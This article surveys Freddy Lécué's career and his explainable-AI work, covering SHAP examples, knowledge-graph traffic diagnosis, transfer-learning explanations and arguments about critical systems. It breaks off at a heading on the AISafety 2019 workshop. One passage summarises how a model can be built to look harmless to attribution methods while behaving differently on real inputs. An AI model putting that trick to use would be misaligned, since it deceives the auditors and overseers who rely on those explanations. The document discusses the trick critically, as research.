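# Freddy Lécué: explainable AI for critical systems and finance, and the AISafety 2019 workshop

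## Lécué's career and the basic ideas of explainable AI

Freddy Lécué (also written Lecue) is a French computer scientist who works on explainable AI (XAI), methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. He began with the semantic web, an effort to describe data on the web formally enough that programs can draw conclusions from it, and later applied the same tools to machine learning. Apart from three years at a British university, he has spent his career in industry, at Orange, IBM, Accenture, Thales, J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo.

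Much of Lécué's writing concerns critical systems, such as trains and aircraft, whose failure can cause death, injury or heavy loss. He argues that the industries that run them will not adopt machine learning on a large scale without explanations. His summary of a 2019 talk, included in the speaker profile *Freddy Lecue*, makes the same argument and adds robustness and trust as conditions.

### Career

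From 2005 to 2008 Lécué was a research engineer at Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telephone company, where he worked on the composition of semantic web services. A web service is a program that other programs can call over a network, such as one that returns a flight's departure time. Composing services means chaining them so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Semantic web services come with formal descriptions of what they take and return, which a reasoning program can use to work out whether two services fit together. ML Anthology's *Lecue, Freddy*, a list of his papers at machine-learning venues, begins with a 2007 paper on this subject, written with Alexandre Delteil.

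He completed his doctorate in 2008 and moved to the University of Manchester, where he was a research fellow until 2011. He continued to work on the same subject, but for a different intended user. *Freddy Lécué*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists several titles from these years about ways for business users and other "end users" to assemble services themselves. His most frequent co-author at Manchester was Nikolay Mehandjiev.

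IBM Research hired Lécué in 2011 for its Smarter Cities Technology Center in Dublin, where he was lead investigator of the knowledge representation and reasoning group. His research moved from services to streams of city data, mainly traffic data. He and his colleagues built STAR-CITY, a system for diagnosing road congestion, and deployed it in Dublin, Bologna, Miami and Rio. In 2015 he received his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research.

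Between 2016 and 2018 he worked at Accenture Labs, the research division of the consulting company, also in Dublin. The speaker profile lists him as "AI R&D Lead" there, while AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2023), the page of a tutorial he gave at a large AI conference, lists him as principal scientist and research manager. He now worked on corporate clients' problems with abnormal expense claims, risky contracts and credit applications. His paper titles at IBM had used the word "diagnosing" for traffic jams, but from 2016 the titles in dblp used "explaining" for expense claims, and in 2018 he co-wrote a paper called *Explainable AI: The New 42?* with Randy Goebel and others. The two words are close in meaning, but a diagnosis gives the cause of an event in the world, such as a jam, whereas an explanation in the XAI sense gives the reason for a model's output, so an account can succeed as one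 and fail as the other.

Lécué was chief AI scientist at CortAIx, Thales's AI research centre in Montreal, from January 2019 to August 2022. Thales is a French defence and aerospace group that at the time also made railway signalling systems. His papers from these years cover a platform for explaining machine-learning systems, image recognition for the very wide-angle cameras on self-driving vehicles, and a way to predict, with explanations, the codes on official notices that warn pilots of hazards.

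Alongside his posts at Thales and J.P. Morgan, Lécué was a research associate of Wimmics, a team at the Sophia Antipolis site of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. This was a secondary affiliation, though biographies sometimes list it beside his industry post, which can make Inria look like an employer between jobs.

In August 2022 he joined J.P. Morgan in New York as an AI research director, where he worked on explanations for credit models and language models. Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist on leave from Carnegie Mellon University, had led the bank's AI research group since its creation in 2018 and co-wrote several of his papers. She announced her departure on 19 February 2026, as Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*.

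Lécué had left before her. In December 2025, at the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Lécué and Pogalur presented *Empowering Financial Services with Trustworthy Frontier AI at Wells Fargo*, on the bank's use of advanced AI. The draft agenda for an April 2026 event, RE-WORK's *Shape the Future of Finance with AI in New York*, gives his title as "Frontier AI Head / Managing Director" at Wells Fargo. This is the latest evidence of his post, so he is probably still there in late 2026, but that is unconfirmed. His talk on that agenda is about validating generative AI and AI agents with a panel of evaluators, which a program selects and combines according to context and reliability. The abstract presents this as a way to gain confidence in AI in "critical settings" and does not mention explanations. It shows him seeking trust in AI through evaluation rather than explanation, though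 one abstract is thin evidence that he has changed his mind.

### Basic ideas of explainable AI

In 2019 Nicholas McCarthy, Mohammad Karzand and Lécué published *Amsterdam to Dublin Eventually Delayed?*, a paper on predicting the delays of low-cost airlines. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a model takes two inputs about tonight's flight on that route, the carrier and the hour of departure, and outputs 0.7, meaning a 70% chance that the flight will be late. A passenger or the airline's duty manager asks why the model gave that figure.

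If the model is simple enough, the manager can read the answer off it. The model might be a printed table of points that starts at 0.2 and adds a set amount for this carrier and another for an evening departure. Anyone can redo the sum, and the explanation cannot misdescribe the model because it is the whole model. But a table with four hundred rows is much harder to follow than one with two, even if every row is plain. Lécué later co-wrote a paper whose title asks whether logistic models, a standard example of the readable kind, are really interpretable.

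McCarthy, Karzand and Lécué used an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequential data. It computes its output from many numerical weights, none of which a duty manager could interpret. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. This lets a company keep whichever model predicts best, but the explanation, like the prediction, can be wrong.

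Feature attribution is the most common form of post-hoc explanation. It assigns each input (each "feature") a score for how much it contributed to the output, and the manager might see "carrier: +0.3, hour: +0.2". SHAP, a widely used method, takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it, a program needs to know what the model would output if it had only some of the inputs. It estimates this by holding some inputs at tonight's values, filling in the others from past flights, and averaging the model's outputs. For the example:

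| Inputs held at tonight's values | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Carrier only | 0.45 |
| Hour only | 0.35 |
| Carrier and hour | 0.70 |

If the program adds the carrier first, the output rises from 0.20 to 0.45, a gain of 0.25. If it adds the carrier after the hour, the output rises from 0.35 to 0.70, a gain of 0.35. The carrier's score is the average of the two gains, 0.30. The same steps for the hour give gains of 0.15 and 0.25, and so a score of 0.20. Together the scores make up 0.50, exactly the distance between the average flight (0.20) and tonight's (0.70). For a model with n inputs the general formula is

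φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output when the program holds only the inputs in S at their actual values. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average over all the orders in which inputs could be added. The number of values of v required grows from four for two inputs to more than a million for twenty, so programs that apply SHAP to an arbitrary model usually estimate the scores from a sample.

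The manager learns from "carrier: +0.3" that the carrier pushed this prediction up, and by more than the hour did. The score doesn't measure how far the prediction would fall with a different carrier. With the hour fixed, replacing tonight's carrier with a typical mix lowers the output from 0.70 to 0.35, a drop of 0.35 rather than 0.3. The score also doesn't show that the carrier causes delays, since this airline may simply fly from crowded airports. Nor does it identify what about the carrier matters, which is probably what the manager wanted to know.

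An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it sounds convincing. Suppose someone tells the manager that the model predicts a delay because of fog at Amsterdam. Even if fog is what delays the flight, the explanation is unfaithful, because the model's only inputs are the carrier and the hour. A faithful explanation, on the other hand, might sound absurd if a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data, such as one involving the last digit of the flight number. That explanation would still be useful, because it would reveal a fault in the model that a more sensible-sounding explanation would hide.

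Attribution scores can also be unfaithful. When a program fills in missing inputs from other flights, it can create flights that never occur, such as a carrier at an hour when it does not fly. The scores then depend partly on how the model treats impossible cases. Someone could exploit this to hide a model's real workings by building it to produce harmless-looking results on the artificial flights and behave differently on real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues described attacks on post-hoc explanation methods in a 2020 paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (LIME is another attribution method). Researchers still cite it in the debate over the field's foundations. One example is *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for explainability research to put foundations before ad-hoc methods.

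Lécué's earlier field supplies a different kind of material for explanations, the knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between entities. For example, it might record that tonight's flight departs from Amsterdam and that Amsterdam has a runway closure this evening. Such a graph often has an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations with rules that a program can use to draw conclusions. One rule could be that every runway closure is a capacity restriction, and another that any flight leaving an airport with a capacity restriction is exposed. From these facts and rules, a program can conclude that tonight's flight is exposed, although nobody entered that fact. Real graphs are far larger. For a 2021 talk, Lécué described one with 4,233,000 resources, the semantic web's term for the things a graph describes. He used it to explain how a system recognises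 objects.

Knowing about the runway closure is much more useful to the manager than a score such as "Carrier: +0.3". The closure is a statement about the airport that someone can check with a phone call. The manager can also apply it to the next three departures and knows that a change of aircraft will not help. The score allows none of this because it refers only to columns of the model's input data.

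Still, the runway closure explains the delay more obviously than it explains the prediction. In the summary of his 2019 talk, Lécué defined the core of explainability as "how to communicate knowledge which explains a decision in a human-comprehensible way". Under that definition, people must be able to understand the explanation, but it is left open whether the explanation must match the model's computation. If facts from the graph are among the model's inputs, one can test whether the model used the closure by removing it and running the model again. If the output falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the model was using it. If the output stays at 0.7, the closure tells the manager about conditions in Amsterdam but not about how the model made its prediction.

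## Explaining predictions with knowledge graphs

Lécué first used knowledge graphs to diagnose traffic jams and later to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. The evidence for his traffic systems is stronger, partly because diagnosing a jam doesn't require an explanation that matches how a model works.

### City traffic

At IBM in Dublin, Lécué worked with live data from about 1,000 buses. Every 20 seconds the data gave each bus's position and delay, and whether it was in congestion. Two websites listed an average of 187 public events a day, and the city supplied about 51 daily records of road works.

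To combine these sources, his programs translated each record into statements in a shared ontology. This produced an ontology stream, a sequence of ontologies that each describe the city at a given moment. The facts change from one ontology to the next, but the background rules stay the same. One rule is that a road with a bus in heavy traffic is a jammed road, and another is that traffic cannot be both light and heavy. Lécué wrote the rules in EL++, a logic that limits what rules can express so that programs can work out their consequences quickly.

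Lécué (2012), in *Diagnosing Changes in An Ontology Stream*, gives the example of a jam on Dawson road. In snapshot 6, both Dawson road and the adjacent Canal road are clear. Canal road jams in snapshot 7, a concert starts there in snapshot 8, and Dawson road jams in snapshot 9. The program then works as follows:

1. It finds that "Dawson road is free" (snapshot 8) contradicts "Dawson road is jammed" (snapshot 9). A contradiction like this marks a major change that needs a diagnosis.
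2. It searches the earlier snapshots for other contradictions and finds two. Canal road went from free to jammed, and the concert went from inactive to active.
3. It discards changes in facts that had held only briefly. Traffic lights switch between red and green all day, which explains nothing.
4. It uses the road map to connect the remaining changes to Dawson road, and shortens the result.

The diagnosis is that Dawson road is next to an active event on a jammed road. This shows only that the other changes happened earlier and nearby. If a burst water main missing from the data had caused the jam, the program would still give the concert as the cause. Lécué writes only that Dawson road "could" have jammed for these reasons. He measured the program's speed but not its accuracy, and found that a diagnosis took between 4.2 and 16.4 seconds with six hours of data on 100 roads. In *Towards Scalable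 Exploration of Diagnoses in an Ontology Stream*, Lécué adds that one anomaly can have many different explanations, depending on which version of the ontology the program uses.

Lécué, Schumann and Sbodio, in *Applying Semantic Web Technologies for Diagnosing Road Traffic Congestions*, used past traffic to estimate how likely each cause was. They had 217 days of bus data from 2011. For each road and time of day, their program calculated

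p = [P(jam | event) − P(jam | no event)] / P(jam | event)

In their example, a road has a jam on 50% of the days with a certain event and on 20% of the days without it. If these were the figures for Dawson road and the concert, p would be (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. There would be jams on 50 of every 100 concert days, of which 20 would have happened anyway, so the concert would have caused the other 30. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to estimate what share of the disease among smokers comes from smoking.

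The calculation assumes that concert days are otherwise like other days. If most concerts are on Fridays, and Dawson road jams on 40% of Fridays without a concert, the fair figure is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2. The program has counted ordinary Friday traffic as an effect of the concert.

The ontology is most useful for an event with no history of its own, such as a new concert. The program looks for a past event of the same type, or failing that a broader, narrower or overlapping type, then uses its probability and reports how the two events differ. In one example, the past event had a probability of 0.5 and the new one has a larger and younger audience, so the program gives a probability of at least 0.5. A traffic controller can see from these differences how rough the comparison is, whereas a purely statistical program would have only two different event names.

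*A Prototype for Semantic based Diagnosis of Road Traffic Congestions*, by Sbodio, Lecue and Schumann, describes an interface that shows the controller a map of congested roads. For a selected jam, it gives the cause, details from the original record (such as a notice of road maintenance) and a figure for the explanation's accuracy. The whole process took at most 19.5 seconds, just under the 20 seconds between bus updates.

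Predicting jams required a different method, which Lécué and Pan introduced in *Predicting Knowledge in an Ontology Stream* (2013). Lécué, Tucker and colleagues built it into a system that Dublin's traffic controllers were trying out at the time, described in *Predicting Severity of Road Traffic Congestion using Semantic Web Technologies* (2014). To predict the traffic on Dame Street on a showery evening, the program first searches for similar snapshots in the past. It counts the facts each shares with the present and the facts that differ, with a penalty for contradictions. It then searches for rules that connect one stream of data to another. One rule is that a road has heavy traffic if there is an accident on an adjacent road and the humidity is "optimum". The program keeps rules that have held often and reliably in similar conditions, and drops any whose conclusion contradicts other known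 facts.

The rule that produces a prediction also faithfully explains it. A controller who reads the rule about accidents can also see that humidity probably has little to do with it. But this method takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of facts. The database had trouble with more than about 110 days of history.

Lécué and colleagues used 60 days of data to predict congestion an hour ahead. Their system was more accurate overall than an existing statistical method, but much slower. It gained most from road works data, event data and incident reports on Twitter, which are largely text that the statistical method could not interpret.

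The diagnosis and prediction tools became parts of STAR-CITY. In *Semantic Traffic Diagnosis with STAR-CITY*, Lécué, Tucker and colleagues describe extending the system from Dublin to Bologna, Miami and Rio. It diagnosed congestion affecting buses in Bologna, "bunching" (buses on one route arriving together) in Miami, and late running in Rio. To test the diagnoses, they compared a day's results in each city with the explanations of local transport experts. The comparison covered 2,800 anomalies in Dublin, 240 in Bologna, 1,190 in Miami and 3,100 in Rio.

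Accuracy was highest in Miami, which had the most sources of data, and lowest in Bologna, which had the fewest. Extending the history from 60 to 480 days made the diagnoses 1.5 times as accurate. The ontology had a larger effect. When the researchers reduced it to a basic vocabulary, the program could no longer tell many events apart, and the original version outperformed the reduced one by 186%. Moving to a much more expressive logic added less than 1%, so a fairly simple logic was enough.

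The experts are an imperfect standard, however, because they were also estimating the causes. They may well have looked at the same concerts and road works as the program and made the same mistakes. Agreement with them shows that the program gave the answer a professional would give. That was useful to a control room in 2014, but it does not establish what caused the jams.

### Transfer learning

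A model of a city's traffic goes out of date as the city changes. *Learning from Ontology Streams with Semantic Concept Drift* (Lécué, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used ontology streams to address this. A similar problem arises when people move a model to a new place. In transfer learning, a model trained in one setting (the source) helps train a model for another (the target). This is useful when the target has little data, but it can make the new model worse.

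Chen, Lécué and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge-based Transfer Learning Explanation*, tried to explain to non-specialists why a transfer helps or harms predictions. They predicted delayed departures in the United States, and treated each combination of airline, origin and destination as a separate setting. In one example, transfer from Delta's flights from Chicago to Los Angeles improves predictions for American Airlines' flights from Chicago to San Francisco, but harms predictions for JetBlue's flights from Los Angeles to New York.

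The researchers used a convolutional neural network, whose early layers learn patterns in the data and whose later layers turn those patterns into a prediction. They copied the early layers from the source to the target in two ways. In a "hard" transfer they left the copied layers as they were and retrained only the later ones, while in a "soft" transfer they retrained everything. They compared both with a model trained on the target alone and combined the results into a Feature Transferability Index:

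FTI = (ω₁ · FGI − ω₂ · FSI) / (ω₁ + ω₂)

FGI is the gain from soft transfer, FSI is the loss from hard transfer, and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ are normally both 1. For example, suppose the target model scores 80% alone, 84% after soft transfer and 78% after hard transfer. The gain is 4 points and the loss is 2, so the index is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 point. The transfer helped a little, but the copied layers needed adjusting.

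The explanations are facts that correlate with this index. The program collects candidates from the flight data and from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and keeps those whose correlation is strong enough, whether positive or negative. Chen and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of evidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | A statistic about the two settings as a whole | The share of facts they have in common |
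| Particular narrator | A single fact | The flights depart from San Francisco, which goes with harmful transfers |
| Core context | A combination of facts | The flights leave Chicago O'Hare for an airport in California |

An airline manager could understand any of these more easily than a list of network weights. But the facts only correlate with success, and a program that tests many facts from a large graph will find some that correlate by chance or stand in for something else. *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* (2019), a short paper on the same approach, includes a rule that any carrier with a stock price is a listed company. Suppose that transfers between listed carriers tend to go well. Being listed would then count as evidence, even if the network had no data on stock prices and the real reason was that listed carriers are large.

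A reliable correlation may be enough for choosing a source, because a manager deciding which route's model to reuse does not need to know why it works. In *Augmenting Transfer Learning with Semantic Reasoning*, Lécué, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this choice with the ontology, using it to decide when to transfer and what to transfer. Their running example transfers from Irish road traffic to British traffic and involves three measurements.

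Variability is the share of facts that differ between the settings. In the example, six of the nine facts differ, so their variability is 2/3. The outcomes to predict, "cleared" and "disrupted", are the same in both countries, so their variability is 0. The average of the two figures is 1/3, which the researchers call moderate.

Transferability measures how much a fact from the source improves the target model. In the example, a disruption on one road scores 0.1, and another road being clear scores 0.07.

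Consistency is 1 if the fact is compatible with the target's ontology and 0 if it contradicts it. Under the example's Irish rules, a certain class of road is clear when an adjacent main road has medium traffic, but under the British rules it is disrupted in the same conditions. The fact that scored 0.07 therefore contradicts the British ontology.

The method turns these measurements into lists of numbers and adds them to TrAdaBoost, a transfer learning algorithm that reweights training examples as it learns. Lécué and colleagues applied it to forecasts of bus delays and air quality and reported high performance on both.

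Because the ontology now affects the training, its value is easier to test than that of a separate explanation. One can train the model with and without it and compare the forecasts. But a better forecast doesn't show that the facts behind it are true. Under the researchers' definitions, a fact can improve the target model and be false in the target setting, as the 0.07 example shows. Citing that fact as the reason for a forecast might explain the forecast faithfully, but it would certainly mislead people about British roads.

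### Classifiers and the problem of faithfulness

*Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) explains individual outputs of a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. Its example uses records of 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model uses a patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer to predict whether the patient will survive for at least five years. It predicts survival for the patient in the example, who was 30 years old, had the operation in 1964 and had one affected node.

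The classifier is a k-nearest-neighbour model, which bases its prediction on the most similar patients in the training data. The explanation method first selects some of these neighbours, along with patients at the outer edge of the data. It selects patients from both classes, because people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the model made one prediction rather than another.

Next, it translates the patients' data into concepts from an ontology. A patient aged 35 in 1963 becomes a member of the Silent Generation, which the paper defines as people born between 1925 and 1941. The program looks for a small set of concepts that covers many of the selected patients, and uses more general concepts where it can. For the survivors it finds "Silent Generation", "operation in the 1960s" and "no positive node". It then removes concepts that also describe the patients who died, which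 leaves only "Silent Generation", with a weight of 0.85. The main contrasting concept for the patients who died is the G.I. Generation, the one before. The program therefore answers that the model predicts survival because the patient belongs to the Silent Generation.

This is easy to understand, but it may not be why the model made the prediction. "Silent Generation" is not one of the inputs, although one can work it out from the age and the year of operation. A patient who was 44 in 1969 was born in about 1925 and belongs to the Silent Generation, while one who was 34 in 1958 was born in about 1924 and does not. If the model favours younger patients, it will favour the second, but the explanation implies that it would favour the first. The explanation also omits lymph nodes, which a doctor would probably ask about first.

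A nearest-neighbour model is an odd choice for this method. The model computes its prediction from the nearest patients, so listing them would already explain the prediction faithfully. The method adds patients from the edge of the data, who may have played no part in the prediction, and this makes the explanation less faithful.

Lécué and Wu say that they are addressing how informative an explanation is, and that they do not offer a complete solution to "correct" explanations. They also draw on social science research which found that people choose explanations by their relevance. Aiming for informative, relevant explanations is reasonable for teaching someone about a group of patients, but much less so for deciding whether to trust a prediction. The paper has no experiment or user study to show that the explanations help with either.

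Lécué used a higher-stakes example at Thales. In his 2021 talk, as summarised in *Freddy Lecue*, a machine-learning system identifies an object as a mine by comparing it with similar observations, but cannot give a reason that a person would recognise. His solution was a system that draws a "human-like explanation" from the graph of over four million resources.

As an invented example, suppose most of the mines in the training images lay on sand, and the network learned to recognise the sand. It then labels a barrel on a sandy seabed as a mine. The graph supplies the facts that mines are rounded, made of metal and found on the seabed. These facts also fit the barrel, so an operator who reads them will be more confident in a wrong answer.

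The main objection to explanations drawn from outside knowledge is that if a program looks up facts using only the network's label, every network that outputs "mine" gets the same explanation, including one that outputs labels at random. The talk summary doesn't describe how the Thales system selected its facts, so it may have used more than the label. One could test this by scrambling the network's weights and checking whether the explanations change for objects that keep the same label. If the explanations stay the same, they contain no information about how the network works.

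These papers mostly measure other things: the speed of a diagnosis, its agreement with experts, the correlation of a fact with successful transfer, and the accuracy of forecasts. Only the traffic rules avoid the objection by design, because each rule is both the prediction and its explanation.

A later paper by Guan, Lécué and others, *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024, listed in ML Anthology), applies knowledge to neurons, the individual computing units inside a network. Neurons are a better place to look for a faithful explanation because researchers can intervene on them. If researchers switch off a neuron that responds to beds and the network stops recognising bedrooms, they have good evidence that the network was using the bed. Without such a test, a neuron's label can be misleading.

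The same list includes KnowHalu, a 2025 method by Zhang, Lécué and others that uses outside knowledge to detect false statements by language models. The objection doesn't apply here, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

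## The case for explanation in critical systems, his tutorials and the AISafety 2019 workshop

Lécué's argument that critical industries need explainable AI appears briefly in the talk summaries in *Freddy Lecue* and more fully in a survey paper, *On the role of knowledge graphs in explainable AI* (2020). The argument has three premises.

1. Industries with critical systems need robustness, trust and above all explanation before they adopt machine learning at scale.
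2. Machine learning alone does not give reasons in terms that people understand.
3. Knowledge graphs can supply those terms.

He concludes that combining machine learning with knowledge graphs opens the way to adoption.

In the draft he submitted to the journal *Semantic Web*, Lécué supports the first premise with two uses for explanations. They can help engineers debug a system and help operators decide in real time whether to follow a recommendation. He expects both uses to increase acceptance and trust. He cites no survey of companies and names no company that rejected machine learning for lack of explanations, so the premise rests mostly on his own experience in industry.

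Thales, his former employer, still takes a similar view. *It is vital that humans remain at the centre of the decision-making* gives the example of a digital co-pilot that suggests a manoeuvre. The pilot has to understand the reason quickly to decide whether to act on it. *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, also from Thales, adds that designers need explanations to debug the system and auditors need them to certify it. But Thales sells such systems, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

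For the second premise, Lécué argues that feature attribution only picks up correlations, and that neural networks are worse because their explanations do not represent any logic of the task. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier, but a person still has to work out what the highlighted patch means. The complaint is fair for complex models but not for all of machine learning. Lécué himself lists linear regression and decision trees as models whose reasoning is visible by design. A railway that wanted explanations could use one of those without the graph, if it was accurate enough.

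The third premise is the weakest. Lécué writes that knowledge graphs support inference and causation "natively". They do support inference, but a graph contains a causal relation only if someone has put one there, and "departs from Amsterdam" isn't one. Most of his proposals also describe what graphs *could* do. One is to shorten a large decision tree by merging several questions into one concept. For example, a tree might ask whether it is a weekday, after five and before eight, and a graph could replace all three questions with "evening rush hour". Another is to describe a planning program's actions in words that non-experts know.

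Lécué goes through ten areas of AI in this way, from game theory to robotics, and finds an opportunity for knowledge graphs in each. He reports no experiments, and he accepts that building such knowledge into neural networks is an open challenge. One of the journal's reviewers called the paper "a nice overview", which seems fair.

He nevertheless draws the strong conclusion that significant progress on explanation could "only" come from combining complex AI with "semantic layers". In the preface to a book from the same year, *Knowledge Graphs for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tiddi, Lécué and Hitzler make the more modest and much more defensible claim that symbolic methods and machine learning have complementary strengths.

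### Adoption and safety

Lécué argues mainly that explanations help companies adopt a system. Whether they make it safer is a separate question, but people could easily think he has shown that they do, because his examples are trains and mines.

Explanations can increase trust in a system while making it less safe. In an invented example, a self-driving train detects something on the track 1,000 times and each time recommends going on. Twenty of the recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, the human supervisor overrules 15 of the wrong recommendations and 200 of the right ones. With explanations that always sound convincing, the supervisor overrules only 10 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. Acceptance rises from 78.5% to 94% and needless stops fall from 200 to 50, but the train goes on into danger ten times instead of five. To improve safety, an explanation has to help the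 supervisor tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and a rise in trust doesn't show that it does.

Lécué has a real project of this kind. *Explainable AI in Industry* (2020), a set of tutorial slides by Lecue, Gade and colleagues, describes a train that meets an obstacle. The train's system recommends either going on or returning to the station, and a person must approve the recommendation based on the system's explanation. The system uses semantic segmentation, in which a neural network labels every part of a camera image as track, person, signal and so on. The explanation comes from epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty due to gaps in what it has learned.

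A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several networks and see where they disagree. If five networks all label a shape as a plastic bag, the uncertainty is low, but if two of them label it as a child, the uncertainty is high and the supervisor should stop the train. This helps the supervisor judge how far to rely on the label, but it doesn't explain why the network chose it. In a diagram in his survey, Lécué describes uncertainty as "an alternative to explanation". The train project also uses no knowledge graph, according to the slides, and neither does a project that uses Shapley values to explain aircraft engine performance. So two of his own transport examples count against the claim that progress needs a semantic layer.

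Safety engineers have other ways of showing that a system is safe. They test it, for instance by running the obstacle detector on thousands of kilometres of recorded track and counting the obstacles it misses. They write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They also add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system in operation and stops the train if something goes outside set limits.

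None of these requires anyone to know why the network labelled a shape as a bag. A sceptic can therefore argue that a detector's record determines whether it is safe, with or without explanations. Much of the research on AI safety for industry follows this approach. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, lists one workshop's papers, which include work on test coverage for neural networks, the competence of automated driving functions and decisions at runtime in autonomous vehicles. None of the 13 full papers mentions explanation in its title.

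Lécué doesn't answer this objection directly, but his survey contains two partial replies. The first is that he treats "valid AI", which includes robustness, as a separate part of trustworthy AI, alongside explainability, responsibility and privacy, so explanation adds to testing rather than replacing it. The second is that explanation helps with debugging, which is a stronger argument for safety than he makes it out to be.

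The best example in the 2020 slides is a network that predicted diseases from chest X-rays. Lécué and colleagues report that the attributions fell on marks radiologists had made on the images, not on signs of disease. An ordinary test could miss this fault, because test images from the same hospitals would have the same marks. The network would do well on those images and then fail on unmarked X-rays. In another example, a network predicted whether a molecule binds to a site on DNA. Some atoms had identical attributions even though they were connected differently to other atoms, which led to the discovery that part of the network's design had no effect on its predictions.

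In both cases someone found a fault they could fix, and fixing such faults does make a system safer. Finding them this way requires faithful explanations, but not a knowledge graph. The slides also describe the method's limits. Attributions are useless for a model that answers "true" whenever an image has an even number of black pixels, because every pixel matters equally.

Companies, too, seem to use explanations mostly for debugging. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues found that most of the explanation methods in use served machine-learning engineers rather than the people a model affects. Ankur Taly, a co-author, also presented the 2020 tutorial with Lécué. The finding covers organisations in general, so it doesn't show what a railway would demand, but it suggests that many organisations adopted machine learning without first explaining it to end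 users.

For critical systems, certification probably matters more than the trust of individual users. Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025) notes that these systems go through rigorous certification and that AI means revising the existing standards. In Computer Weekly's *Thales*, the company's chief scientist, Marko Erman, says developers must prove that such AI can be trusted, not merely declare it. He wants to do this with hybrid models that combine data with physics and logic. Lécué has a similar hope of combining learning with formal knowledge, but Erman's aim is to prove reliability.

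Explanation can still be part of that proof. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a project on explainable deep learning for cars, spacecraft and railways. Certification experts, some of them independent, check whether the systems are transparent enough to meet functional safety requirements. This is a better test than asking users whether they feel confident, because an assessor can reject the explanation.

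Lécué seems to have given no public talk or interview about the wider risks of AI, such as losing control of very capable systems. His survey mentions general AI only in passing, as the field's "holy grail". In these writings he is concerned with industrial systems that people cannot question.

### The AAAI tutorials

Lécué presented a tutorial on explainable AI at five successive AAAI conferences, from 2019 to 2023. His co-presenters changed most in 2020, when he presented with researchers from LinkedIn and Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software.

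| Year | Date and place | Length | Co-presenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27 January, Honolulu | Half a day | Costabello, Giannotti, Guidotti, Hitzler, Minervini, Sarker |
| 2020 | 8 February, New York | Three-quarters of a day | Gade, Geyik, Giannotti, Guidotti, Kenthapadi, Minervini, Mithal, Taly |
| 2021 | 3 February, online | 3 hours | Giannotti, Guidotti, Minervini |
| 2022 | 23 February, online | 3 hours | Giannotti, Guidotti, Minervini |
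| 2023 | 7 February (planned), Washington | 4 hours | Giannotti, Guidotti, Minervini |

The 2020 names come from the official programme, AAAI's *Thirty-Fourth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The slides leave out Fosca Giannotti, a data-mining researcher in Pisa, where Riccardo Guidotti also worked. Pasquale Minervini, then at University College London, works on learning from graphs.

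The 2020 slides also link to a tutorial at KDD 2019, a data-mining conference. The LinkedIn and Fiddler presenters appear to have produced that tutorial, and there is no good reason to credit it to Lécué.

The 2023 programme, described in AAAI's *Explainable AI* (2023), began with 20 minutes on why explanations matter and how to evaluate them. Five 40-minute parts followed. One covered explanation across the different fields of AI, and the others covered deep neural networks, knowledge graphs, industrial applications, and coding. The coding part, which dates from 2021, let the audience run explanation programs themselves.

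The 2019 applications that AAAI lists were Accenture's systems for flight delays, risky contracts and expense claims. According to the 2020 slides, an existing technique for predicting delays was 53% accurate and did not estimate them in minutes, so Lécué's team built a model that did, and that explained its predictions by comparison with past flights. For expenses, they built a web application that used public knowledge graphs and listings of social events. A hotel bill that looks excessive might be normal when a large event has filled the city.

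The Thales projects joined the list in 2020, including the train and a "Thales Explainable AI Platform" for critical systems. The slides call explanation "the one asset to have" for deploying AI in such systems on a large scale, a bolder claim than the one in his survey, where robustness and privacy matter too. The platform offered four kinds of explanation:

- Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affected a network's output
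- Shapley values
- counterfactuals, which show how the output would change if the inputs were different
- knowledge graphs

Different operators need different forms of explanation, and Lécué's practice at Thales was evidently broader than his theory.

AAAI's *Explainable AI* (2021) lists eight applications: object detection, obstacle detection for autonomous trains, flight performance, flight delays, contracts, expense claims, credit decisions and medical conditions. The same eight appear in the 2022 and 2023 programmes. If a lack of explanation had been the main obstacle to adoption, we might expect some of these systems to have been in service by 2023. The slides describe the expenses application as running live with real data, but an expenses system is not critical. For the trains, they describe the problem and the methods but give no results and don't indicate whether a railway used the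 methods.

### AISafety 2019 and the SafeAI series

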